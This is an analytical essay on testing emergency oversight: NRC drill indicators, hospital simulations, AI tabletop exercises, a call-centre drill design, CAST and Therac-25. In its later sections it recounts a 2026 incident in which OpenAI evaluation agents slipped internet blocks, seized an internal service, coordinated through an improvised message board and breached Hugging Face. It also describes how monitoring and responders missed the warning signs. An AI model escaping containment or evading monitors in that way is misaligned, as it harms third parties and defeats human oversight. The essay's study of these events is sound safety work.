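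An action succeeds only if it is timely and accurate. The notification form includes the level of emergency, the wind direction, whether the plant is releasing radioactive material, and whether the event is real or a drill. A slightly wrong wind speed doesn't count as an error unless it would lead to the wrong advice. An action fails if someone running the drill prompts the participant, even if the participant then gets it right. A wrong classification counts as one failure rather than several, since the later messages depend on it.

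Companies combine the results of drills, exercises and real emergencies over the previous two years into one percentage:

drill and exercise performance = 100 × timely and accurate actions / opportunities to perform them

A general emergency usually provides four opportunities: classifying the emergency, notifying the authorities, recommending protective action and notifying the authorities of that recommendation. A crew that does the first three properly but takes 20 minutes to pass on the recommendation scores 75% for that event.

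A companion indicator measures the share of people in key emergency roles who have taken part in drills. Both indicators have thresholds with consequences, set out in the version of the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) that took effect in January 2025.

| Band | Timely and accurate actions | Key staff taking part | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | At least 90% | At least 80% | The company corrects its own weaknesses under routine inspection |
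| White | 70% to just under 90% | 60% to just under 80% | The NRC may increase its oversight |
| Yellow | Below 70% | Below 60% | The NRC has to take specific action |

Unlike other indicators, the drill indicators have no red band for an unacceptable loss of safety margin, because the NRC knows of no drill score at which the risk would justify shutting a plant down.

Without the participation indicator, a company could rehearse one team several times and count only its final performance. Some in the industry objected that participation measures activity, and that the rule would penalise plants with more emergency staff than regulations require. The NRC kept the indicator but counts a drill towards participation only if its results also count towards the success rate.

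### Where the 90% threshold came from

The NRC wanted the threshold to mark the limit of normal performance. Its staff lacked records of most drills, so they set the threshold using inspection reports on exercises from 1994 to 1997. They assumed that each exercise contained ten opportunities and that every action had succeeded unless inspectors reported a problem. This gave 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96%.

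They then used the square root of the average success rate, which they put at 9.7, as its standard deviation. Subtracting 9.7 from 96 gave about 87%, which they rounded up to 90% for the green threshold. Subtracting three times 9.7 gave 67%, rounded up to 70%.

The NRC concedes that this use of the standard deviation may not be mathematically rigorous. In fact it makes no sense. The square root of 96 is about 10, but the square root of the same rate written as 0.96 is 0.98, or 98 percentage points. The usual formula for the standard deviation of a success rate p over n independent opportunities is

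√(p(1 − p)/n)

The NRC expected a typical plant with one reactor to have about 60 opportunities a year, or 120 over two years. At an average success rate of 96.4%, the standard deviation of a plant's two-year score is 1.7 percentage points. An average plant would then fall below 90% by chance in fewer than one two-year period in a thousand. Chance matters more in practice, because failures tend to cluster in the same drill. Even so, a plant that scores 91% is probably well below average, and it is still rated green.

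90% is still a defensible threshold for nuclear plants. Experts from the NRC, the states and the industry agreed that it was a high standard for an emergency programme, and a regulator may reasonably reserve its attention for plants far below average. But an AI deployer has no reason to adopt the same figure. A call centre should set its thresholds according to how much harm each kind of failure would do.

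Combining all the actions into one percentage can also hide a serious weakness. The NRC considered using three separate indicators, but it expected a typical plant to make only about five protective action recommendations a year, too few for their own indicator. At that rate, a plant could make ten recommendations over two years, give the public the wrong advice every time, do everything else correctly and still stay green with a score of 110 out of 120, or 92%. The NRC argues that all the actions depend on the same training, procedures and equipment, and that diagnosing weaknesses is the company's job. Inspectors would probably notice such an extreme case, but they would learn of it sooner if companies published the counts for each action next to the total.

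Holding more drills can also raise the score. A plant with 107 successes in 120 opportunities is at 89.2%, just inside the white band. One more exercise with ten successes in ten opportunities brings it to 117 out of 130, exactly 90%, and back into the green band. The NRC considered limiting the number of opportunities that count, then decided that encouraging a struggling plant to practise was an advantage. That is reasonable if the extra drills are as hard as the others. Companies have to identify in advance which drills will count and can't remove one because it went badly, but they could still schedule an easy one.

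### Good scores and fewer inspections

The drill indicator may no longer distinguish one plant from another. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper by the NRC's executive director for operations, compares all the agency's performance indicators in 2000–2014 and 2015–2024. The average number of results outside the green band each year fell by 86%, and every such result in the later period involved a disturbance in a plant's operation, which implies that the drill indicator stayed green at every plant for ten years. Plants may have become very good at handling emergencies, or only at these drills. The airport screeners' near-maximum scores raised the same doubt, and harder scenarios would help to resolve it here too.

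The NRC treated the industry's record as a reason to inspect less. In March 2026 its commissioners voted for a programme that, together with related changes, reduces routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that inspectors will review every two years, instead of every year, how companies evaluate their drills. They will still evaluate the exercises on site. The NRC will also end the separate inspection that verifies the indicators and move parts of it into other inspections. King justifies ending it by pointing out that it had led to very few findings.

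Companies grade most of their own drills, so outside checks make their scores more credible. A high score is a reason to reduce those checks only if they have shown that companies grade themselves accurately. The small number of findings is some evidence of this, but the evidence would be stronger if the NRC occasionally graded a random sample of drills itself and compared its results with the companies' own.

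The NRC is also giving companies more control over security exercises, in which a mock force attacks the plant. In the current three-year cycle, a company may write the scenario, but the NRC chooses the targets and the routes of attack. This seems a good division of work, because the company knows the site but can't choose the attack it would most like to face. Morgan Lewis reports that after this cycle, the NRC will observe an exercise that the company runs.

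The emergency rules may change further. In July, the NRC (2026) proposed making performance-based emergency planning available to all types of reactor. Its staff planned to start reviewing the indicators one by one in January.

### Unannounced simulations in hospitals

Hospitals run shorter exercises during ordinary shifts to look for latent safety threats, which are hidden faults in equipment, staffing or procedure that harm nobody until an emergency exposes them. One example is a defibrillator with a flat battery, which a hospital would not discover by asking doctors whether they know how to use the device.

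*In situ simulation* (Patterson, Geis and colleagues, 2013) describes a year of unannounced drills in a working paediatric emergency department. Staff on duty treated a simulated patient in a critical condition for 10 minutes, then spent 10 minutes discussing what had happened. Over 90 simulations, 218 staff identified 73 latent safety threats, including faulty equipment and uncertainty about who was responsible for what.

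The study supports using such simulations to find faults more than to train staff, since video recordings showed no improvement in teamwork. The count of 73 threats also needs careful interpretation because it depends on what the staff decided to call a threat, and a missing label could count as much as a broken ventilator. A department that found twice as many might be less safe, or just more observant. The recorded threats are most useful as a list of things to fix, followed by a repeat simulation to check the fixes.

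Running simulations among real patients can disrupt care. In a survey afterwards, 77% of respondents reported little or no effect on clinical care, but almost a quarter reported a larger effect. The hospital cancelled 28% of the simulations at first, and fewer later. Cancelling protects patients, but if staff cancel mainly when they are busy, the simulations mostly test how the department responds on quieter days.

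### Tabletop exercises on AI

Governments have mostly rehearsed AI incidents by talking through them. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour tabletop exercise with more than 50 experts from government and industry about a cyber incident involving an AI system. A second exercise in September covered an incident in financial services. CISA used the lessons in its *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, which describes what information organisations should voluntarily share about AI incidents and how CISA handles it. Testers could base a drill on the playbook by giving a company the evidence of a staged incident and timing how long it takes to send CISA a usable report.

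The research organisation RAND has run longer series of exercises on crises involving advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Each lasted two hours and needed no preparation from the players. They acted as the US president's senior national security officials, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

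In the first of two turns, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war that called for a forceful response, including steps to prevent Chinese action against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to contain it. They didn't think the United States could do both. They thought some measures made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

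In every run, players also wanted to shut down the machines that posed the greatest risk. They didn't know which machines these were, or whether the government could shut them down without shutting down everything else. They had no ranked list of infrastructure to disconnect, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They wanted a ready plan for finding, tracking and switching off compromised systems, and believed the government had never made one.

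*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises developed jointly by RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. They took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large numbers of cyberattacks. The government has publicly supported and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, an equally capable model with few safeguards appears. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, so the government can no longer control its use by putting pressure on one company.

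The officials could not readily say when a series of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis. Without agreed triggers, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also relied on the developer's account of the risk because they had no independent way to assess the model. Acting against a company they had promoted would have meant admitting that their policy had failed.

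A nuclear crew can declare an emergency within 15 minutes partly because others set the thresholds years earlier. Setting thresholds for AI would be harder for governments because no single instrument measures how serious an incident is. They could still agree on provisional triggers, such as attacks that disable three hospitals in a day, and allow a named official to declare a crisis before a trigger is met. A poor trigger that officials can override is probably better than starting to debate the threshold during an attack.

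RAND's *Infinite Potential* on the Societal Warfare games (2026), a later report in the same series, covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers, struggled to work out who was behind the events and to choose a response quickly enough for it to be useful. They also found that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. RAND recommends clarifying who has authority over such campaigns and naming someone to lead when a campaign crosses state borders.

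### Opinions and measurements

Sceptics can fairly object that these exercises produce opinions rather than measurements. In the Robot Insurgency runs, note-takers recorded the discussion, and analysts later decided which issues mattered most. Nobody scored the decisions, and the team made small changes to the scenario between runs. The players also varied widely. The fourth run had 11 current or former government principals and staff, while the third had one member of government staff and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. If junior analysts don't know how to disconnect a power station, that is weak evidence that nobody in government knows.

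Some of the difficulties also came from the script. Players could not identify the attacker in the first turn because the designers had withheld that information. The exercise therefore provides no evidence about how quickly US agencies would trace a real attack. But players chose very different responses depending on the culprit, so it is worth finding out how quickly the agencies could identify one.

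The objection is much weaker when an exercise finds that authority is missing, because people can check that finding elsewhere. If nobody in the room knows who may order a data centre to shut down, the organisers can consult the law and ask the officials who weren't invited. Either someone has the power and the players needed to know, or nobody does. The answer doesn't depend on how realistic the scenario was. The lack of an agreed threshold for a national crisis is a similar finding, and it came from officials who might have to decide whether an incident counts as one.

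Tabletops can also find such gaps with few resources. The four Robot Insurgency runs had 50 places for players in total and used 100 hours of players' time. Designing the scenario and writing up the results took additional time, but a full-scale exercise would have needed the staff and equipment of several agencies. Needing few resources matters most for rare events, which an organisation may never get another chance to practise.

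Organisers could use a tabletop exercise to measure how far participants agree by collecting written answers before the discussion begins. Suppose 12 managers at the call centre each write down who may switch off the ranking at three in the morning, and under what conditions. Seven name the duty supervisor, three name the operations director and two name the supplier. The centre then knows that only seven of the 12 agree, and it can check their answer against the manual. In a discussion, the operations director might have spoken first and everyone else might have gone along. The centre can ask the same question six months later to see whether agreement has improved.

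Even unanimous agreement would not show whether the supervisor could switch the ranking off in time, and it is a mistake for organisations to use a tabletop exercise to find out. If a manager estimates during the discussion that the switch-off would take five minutes, that is an opinion, and the centre could time the switch-off instead.

### Developers' own exercises

AI developers have promised exercises too. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, recommended safety drills at least once a year to practise the company's response to fast-moving emergencies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 promised exercises for incidents such as a security breach involving a model's weights, the trained parameters needed to copy it. Both companies have since revised these documents, so these provisions may no longer apply.

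Outsiders also learn little about performance from a promise to hold drills. The nuclear industry complained about the participation indicator for the same reason, and the NRC's solution would suit AI developers too. It involves publishing the share of staff who took part together with the share of actions they completed correctly and on time. A developer could keep the details of a security scenario secret and still report that its staff took 50 minutes to cut off access to a model when the limit was 30.

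### A drill for the emergency-call centre

An operations-based drill at the call centre should use the real switch and phone numbers and the staff on duty, without delaying anyone who needs an ambulance. The ranking matters only when callers are waiting, so testers schedule the drill for a quiet Sunday morning and bring in enough extra call-takers to answer every call immediately. The supervisor can then switch off the live ranking without affecting how soon anyone gets an answer. If a real caller waits longer than 20 seconds, the testers stop the drill and everyone returns to normal work.

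Staff know that the centre holds drills but not when. The supplier and the city have agreed to take part, but their people on duty have no warning either. Every call connected with the drill begins with the words "this is a drill". Before the drill starts, testers add 40 recorded calls to a separate drill log. In four of them, the caller described a heart attack as indigestion and the system ranked the caller too low. Anyone who dials those four callers' numbers reaches a tester.

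Timing starts when a tester, playing a hospital doctor, phones the supervisor to report that two heart attack patients arrived late that morning. Both patients say they told the call centre about indigestion and then waited a long time. Under the centre's plan, two similar misplaced emergencies count as a ranking failure, so the supervisor now has enough information to declare one.

| Time limit | Action | Counts as a success if |
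|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Declare a ranking failure | The supervisor announces it and records the time |
| 8 minutes | Switch off the ranking | Two call-takers confirm that their screens show calls in order of arrival |
| 15 minutes | Find the other affected callers | Staff have identified all four in the drill log and phoned them back |
| 20 minutes | Reach the supplier | An engineer who can open the system's logs is on the line; a voicemail doesn't count |
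| 30 minutes | Notify the city's duty officer | The message states what failed, since when, how many callers it may affect and how the centre is now answering calls |
| From 40 minutes | Decide whether to restore the ranking | The supervisor keeps it off until stored test calls, including heart attacks, receive the right ranking |

The first three limits come from the 15 minutes the centre has to correct a wrong ranking. Someone who called just before the doctor did would still get an ambulance in time if staff finished the third action within its limit. People who called earlier would already have waited too long, and only faster detection could have helped them. The drill leaves out formal reports to regulators, which have their own legal deadlines.

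For the last action, a tester playing a manager at the supplier phones at 40 minutes and says that the fault is fixed and the ranking can be switched back on. The manager sounds confident but offers no evidence. Many supervisors would be tempted to agree because the caller seems to know the software better than they do.

The centre passes if staff switch off the ranking and find all four callers on time, and keep the ranking off until the test calls succeed. A caller could die if staff get any of these wrong, so success elsewhere can't compensate. Staff may miss one of the other three actions, but the centre then has to find the cause and repeat that action within a month. As in the nuclear indicator, an action fails if a tester has to prompt someone.

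Suppose the supervisor declares the failure after 4 minutes and tries to switch off the ranking, but her password has expired. The only person who can reset it starts work at nine. The centre fails the drill, even though the managers all agreed in the tabletop exercise that she had the authority to act. It gives every supervisor a working emergency login and repeats the drill the following week.

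Even if that drill succeeds, it shows the centre how only one or two supervisors respond. The login should now work for everyone, but other supervisors might hesitate to declare a failure or give in to the supplier's manager. With two drills a month and one supervisor in each, 80% of the centre's 40 supervisors would have had a turn after 16 months. Testers should change the fault and the false reassurance each time, because supervisors will tell one another what happened.

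## Real incidents as tests

In a drill, testers choose the fault and when it starts. A real incident shows whether people notice a fault that nobody chose, without a tester prompting them, and how they cope with it. Investigators who run a case-based test have to reconstruct the fault and the response from whatever records remain.

### Turning an incident into a test

Investigators first write down what each mechanism was meant to do. They should take this from documents that predate the incident, such as the rota, the manual and the supplier's contract, because people who know how things ended may remember their duties differently. They then rebuild the timeline, starting with system logs and phone records and using people's memories to fill the gaps. They mark when the failure began and when people detected it, contained it, attributed it to a cause and reported it. Finally, they ask which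 mechanism could have changed the outcome.

Suppose a software update at 09:00 on Monday makes the call centre's system misread heart attacks that callers describe as indigestion. At 14:00 on Wednesday a call-taker notices an odd ranking and mentions it to a colleague, but nobody tells the supervisor. At 10:00 on Thursday a hospital doctor phones the supervisor about two patients who arrived late, and she switches the ranking off 20 minutes later. The supplier traces the fault to the update on Friday, and the centre reports it to the authorities the following Tuesday.

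The supervisor responded quickly, in 20 minutes, but calls had already been misranked for 73 hours, so taking an hour would have made little difference. The ranking could have been switched off about 20 hours sooner if the call-taker had known whom to tell. The centre's own drill could not have revealed this delay because testers started the clock with the doctor's phone call.

Investigators decide whether a mechanism could have changed the outcome by asking whether anyone had the information, power and time to stop the harm. The call-taker had the information but could not act on it, and the supervisor who could have acted did not have the information. If an incident did not involve a mechanism, it does not show whether that mechanism works.

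### CAST, step by step

Many investigations work backwards to the last person who could have prevented the harm, and stop there. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) to get further, and explains it in her *CAST Handbook* (2019). CAST treats an accident as a failure of control. A hierarchy of controllers, from the operator up to the regulator, is supposed to keep a process within safe limits. Each controller gives instructions to the level below and relies on feedback from it. The analysis has five steps:

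1. **Assemble the basic facts.** Analysts define the system, the hazard and the safety limits that it broke. They list the events without judging anyone, and turn each puzzling event into a question, such as why the call-taker didn't tell the supervisor.
2. **Draw the control structure.** A diagram shows who controls whom, what instructions go down and what feedback comes back up.
3. **Examine each controller.** Analysts ask what each person or organisation was responsible for, what they did, and why it seemed right to them at the time. The answer often lies in the controller's process model, meaning what they believed about the state of the thing they were controlling.
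4. **Look for flaws in the structure as a whole.** These include poor communication, commercial pressure, and changes that slowly made the original safeguards less effective.
5. **Plan the improvements.** Analysts recommend changes, name who will make them and decide how to find out whether they work.

In the call centre, the timeline shows that 20 hours passed between the call-taker's remark and the doctor's call. An analyst using CAST would ask why. Perhaps managers had told call-takers that the supervisor saw everything they did, so reporting an odd ranking seemed pointless. In that case, telling staff to be more vigilant would not help.

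CAST does not produce a score, and two teams could draw the control structure differently. It works best alongside a timeline with measured delays, which others can check.

### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that relied on software alone for safety checks that earlier models had also made with hardware. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients at four hospitals, killing at least three of them. A normal treatment delivers around 200 rads, a unit of radiation dose. The first patient probably received 15,000 to 20,000. Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed who knew what in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

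| Accident | Who heard about it | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have caused the injury | AECL's engineers replied that it could not |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | AECL and the Canadian and US regulators | AECL suspected a faulty switch, could not reproduce the failure, redesigned the switch mechanism anyway and claimed a huge gain in safety |
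| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | The hospital wrote to AECL in January | AECL replied that neither the machine nor an operator's error could have caused the damage, and that it knew of no similar cases |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | The hospital called AECL | AECL's engineers said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem in the building |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | The hospital called AECL, which reported to the FDA | The hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced the overdose and traced it to fast typing |
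| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | AECL and the FDA | AECL found a different software fault, and in February the FDA told it to warn hospitals against routine use |

Each hospital saw only one or two strange injuries and had no easy way of learning about the others. Only AECL had heard about all of them, and it told hospitals that nothing similar had happened. US law required manufacturers, but not yet hospitals, to report such injuries to the FDA, so AECL, which had the most to lose, decided which injuries counted as accidents. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990.

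In CAST terms, AECL had the wrong process model. Its 1983 safety analysis had left out software errors on the assumption that testing had removed them, so its engineers believed that the machine could not overdose anyone. They used this belief to judge each report, when the reports should have made them question it. They also gave too much weight to their failure to reproduce the problem. At Tyler, the overdose occurred only when an experienced operator corrected a setting within about eight seconds, so an engineer who typed slowly would never have seen it.

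The first software fault in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine was found only after five accidents, and a sixth showed that removing it had not made the machine safe. Fewer accidents would have been enough if somebody had collected the reports. By the end of January 1986, the manufacturer, AECL, had heard of three unexplained injuries in eight months from a fleet of only 11 machines. In November 1985, before the third accident, the Canadian regulator had also asked for additional hardware safeguards. An independent check on the position of the machine's turntable would probably have prevented the last four overdoses, whichever software fault caused them. The regulator's request had the best chance of any mechanism in the case to change the outcome, because it did not require anyone to find the fault first.

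### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into some of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI explained in its 26 August technical report that it had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and a test version of GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. The incident tests how OpenAI supervised its own experiments and how both companies responded. Because nobody had deployed the agents as a product, it is weak evidence about how well people oversee a finished one.

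| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action by the agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
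| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says only that staff detected the intrusion "earlier this week". That was probably Monday 13 July. Hugging Face released a longer report later that month. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of that report by the IT company noze, says the agents' last action came after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face therefore took at most about 58 hours to detect and contain the breach, most of them over a weekend.

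Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack, but noze reports that nobody escalated or connected them in time. AI-assisted analysis eventually did so. The company then changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

OpenAI needed much longer. The first alert that led its staff to the agents came more than eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and it was about other agent activity inside OpenAI. Staff made the connection on 20 July, when they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them in its own response. Containment also took several days. OpenAI stopped the evaluation on 20 July, ended all training and use of the main research model on 25 July, and found another version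 from the same model family still running on 29 July.

### When the incident began

Published accounts of the incident mostly agree on the facts but start from different events, on dates between April and July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which begins on 9 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) begins on 7 May, using a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. The table in OpenAI's report goes back to 20 April, when an agent first left a file in a shared software store. The right starting point depends on which mechanism is being tested.

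| Start | What happened | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tried to get around the block on internet access, and failed | When anyone could first have noticed the behaviour |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet, and around then an internal team saw some of this activity | Whether staff's observations reached someone who could act |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator access to an internal service, which led to an alert the next day | Whether responders used their power to stop the evaluation |
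| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again after OpenAI had repaired the service | Whether the repair worked and the decision to restart was sound |
| 9 July | Agents carried out the first action that Hugging Face could recover, on a computer outside its own network | How completely Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack |
| 11 July | Agents obtained internal data from Hugging Face | How fast Hugging Face detected the breach |

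The choice of start date greatly affects the result. OpenAI's detection took eight days if measured from 11 July. If the count starts on 26 May, its staff noticed part of the problem almost immediately, and the failure lay in what happened to that information over the next six weeks.

### The mechanisms that could have stopped it

OpenAI had several opportunities to intervene before 11 July. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a hacking evaluation and found that the agents were using a shared service as an improvised message board. However, the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

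On 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. Responders investigated the next day, found that agents had taken control of it, and shut it down within hours. They rebuilt it and closed the known gaps, and OpenAI reported the vulnerability to the software's developer on 6 July. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and shortly after midnight UTC agents were back on the internet.

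OpenAI had enough time to intervene. The first theft of data from Hugging Face came two weeks after the alert of 27 June, and even on 8 July about 76 hours remained. The responders on 27 June had also detected the activity and correctly identified its source, and they could have had the evaluation stopped.

However, stopping that evaluation might not have been enough. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, and the agents found a new way out within days. If responders had stopped the run a week earlier without understanding what the agents were doing, they might only have made the same repair sooner.

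The decision to restart on 7 July looks more important. OpenAI states that when its teams made the repairs, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Yet responders had found the message board on 27 June, and an internal team had seen it in May. If the leaders had known that separate agents were sharing discoveries, they would have had reason to repair more than individual software faults. They could have kept the evaluations off until the agents had no way to communicate, which would probably have prevented the breach or at least delayed it.

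An investigator using CAST would ask why each decision seemed sensible at the time. Scanning a network is a normal step in hacking, so during a hacking evaluation it may have looked like a sign that the test was working. The on-call staff may also have believed that the agents couldn't reach the outside world. Both explanations are guesses, but if they are right, a better alarm would not have helped much, because the staff would have explained it in the same way. OpenAI has said that it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

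OpenAI's new rules address part of this. If a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning raises a serious alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June the activity was real, so a rule like this would have required a pause even if the staff considered it harmless. OpenAI also states that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, so the 30 minutes would have ended more than 23 hours before it. But OpenAI knew how this incident had unfolded when it made the claim. A convincing test would use incidents that were not used to design the monitor, and would report how often the monitor interrupts ordinary experiments.

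OpenAI might also have identified its role sooner. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers while investigating the attack. If Hugging Face already had that name on 17 July, a routine exchange of technical evidence could have revealed OpenAI's role three days earlier. The attack on Hugging Face was over by 17 July, but agents were still active inside OpenAI, where they gained control of more systems on 19 July.

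### How quickly companies disclosed breaches

Comparing disclosure delays requires knowing when the breach happened, when the company found out, and when it told the public. For OpenAI, these dates were 11, 20 and 21 July, so it took nine days to find out and one day to disclose. Hugging Face disclosed about three days after detection, before it knew who was responsible.

OpenAI looks slower if the comparison includes the warning signs. On 26 May, in an unrelated experiment, its agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no link between this and the July breach, and described it three months later in the August report. The 27 June decision to let the evaluation continue became public in the same report, after 60 days. A company can therefore disclose an incident quickly but take months to disclose the facts that matter most for judging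 its oversight.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July and that the misconfigured evaluations dated back to April. Anthropic's disclosure therefore came at least three months after the earliest of these evaluations, while OpenAI's announcement came ten days after the Hugging Face breach.

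This comparison may be unfair to Anthropic. If its staff discovered the breaches in late July while checking old tests, they reported quickly, and the weakness was in detection. If they had known since April, the weakness was in reporting. Outsiders can't tell which it was without knowing when someone at the company first learned of the breaches, and they would need the same information from Meta to judge its delay.

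Both companies made their announcements after the attack on Hugging Face had become public. The timing may be a coincidence, but one company's disclosure could plausibly lead others to search their own records or make it easier for them to publish. Companies should include all three dates in every disclosure, so that a company that searches its old records and publishes what it finds doesn't seem slower than one that never looks.

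### Hindsight bias

People who know that a decision ended badly tend to judge it more harshly. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient was injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

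The same problem arises in judging the staff who were on call on 27 June. Readers today know that a breach followed the alert two weeks later, but the staff knew only that agents in a hacking evaluation were behaving like hackers. OpenAI concedes, with hindsight, that early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Analysts using CAST are meant to avoid phrases such as "failed to" and "should have", and to explain each decision by what the person knew at the time. This reduces the bias, but the analysts still know how the incident ended, so a blind review would be better. Investigators could take the June alert as it appeared on the screen, remove identifying details and mix it with 29 alerts from evaluations that ended harmlessly. They would then ask 20 experienced responders from other organisations which evaluations they would stop.

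If 16 of the 20 reviewers let the June evaluation continue, replacing the staff would achieve little, and OpenAI would need different rules or better information. If 16 stopped it and also let most of the harmless evaluations run, the original decision was probably poor. If they stopped nearly everything, the review would be weak evidence about the June decision, because reviewers who know they are in a study may be more cautious than people who have to explain an interrupted experiment to their colleagues.

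### Failures without successes

Incident files contain mostly failures, which can make comparisons misleading. Suppose the call-ranking system misplaces 90 urgent calls during day shifts in a year and 10 during night shifts, and supervisors miss 5 on each shift. The incident file would contain five failures from each shift, so the shifts would look equally good. The day supervisors actually caught 94% of the misplaced calls and the night supervisors caught 50%, but these rates can't be calculated from the ten failures alone.

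Evidence about a single incident can have the same bias. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Two of the investigators work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of agents' activity, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records of agents that had used the main message board, including some records from the first set.

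Wijk and colleagues then checked the coverage of their records by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their records had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Investigators of other incidents could use the same check, which compares two sets of records created for different purposes.

Even the larger set covers only agents that found the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Investigators can use the records to explain how the attack developed, but can learn much less from them about why most agents never took part. Some may have had tasks they could solve, and others may have run out of time before they found the board. To prevent the next incident, a team would need a sample of those agents too.

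### Who controls the evidence

OpenAI commissioned the investigation, decided its scope and supplied the data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the findings, gives the same dates, but a footnote in the full report puts the start at 26 June. The difference is small in practice because almost all the records the investigators reviewed date from 7 July or later.

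The limits on subject matter are more serious for a test of governance. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned improvements, the earlier incidents in training, and the later attack on OpenAI's systems. The investigators therefore studied how the agents behaved, not how well people supervised them. The alert of 27 June fell within the dates in the footnote, but nobody outside OpenAI was assigned to judge the decision to continue. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of that decision and of the restart on 7 July.

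Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about their constraints. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting choices, though they stand by their findings.

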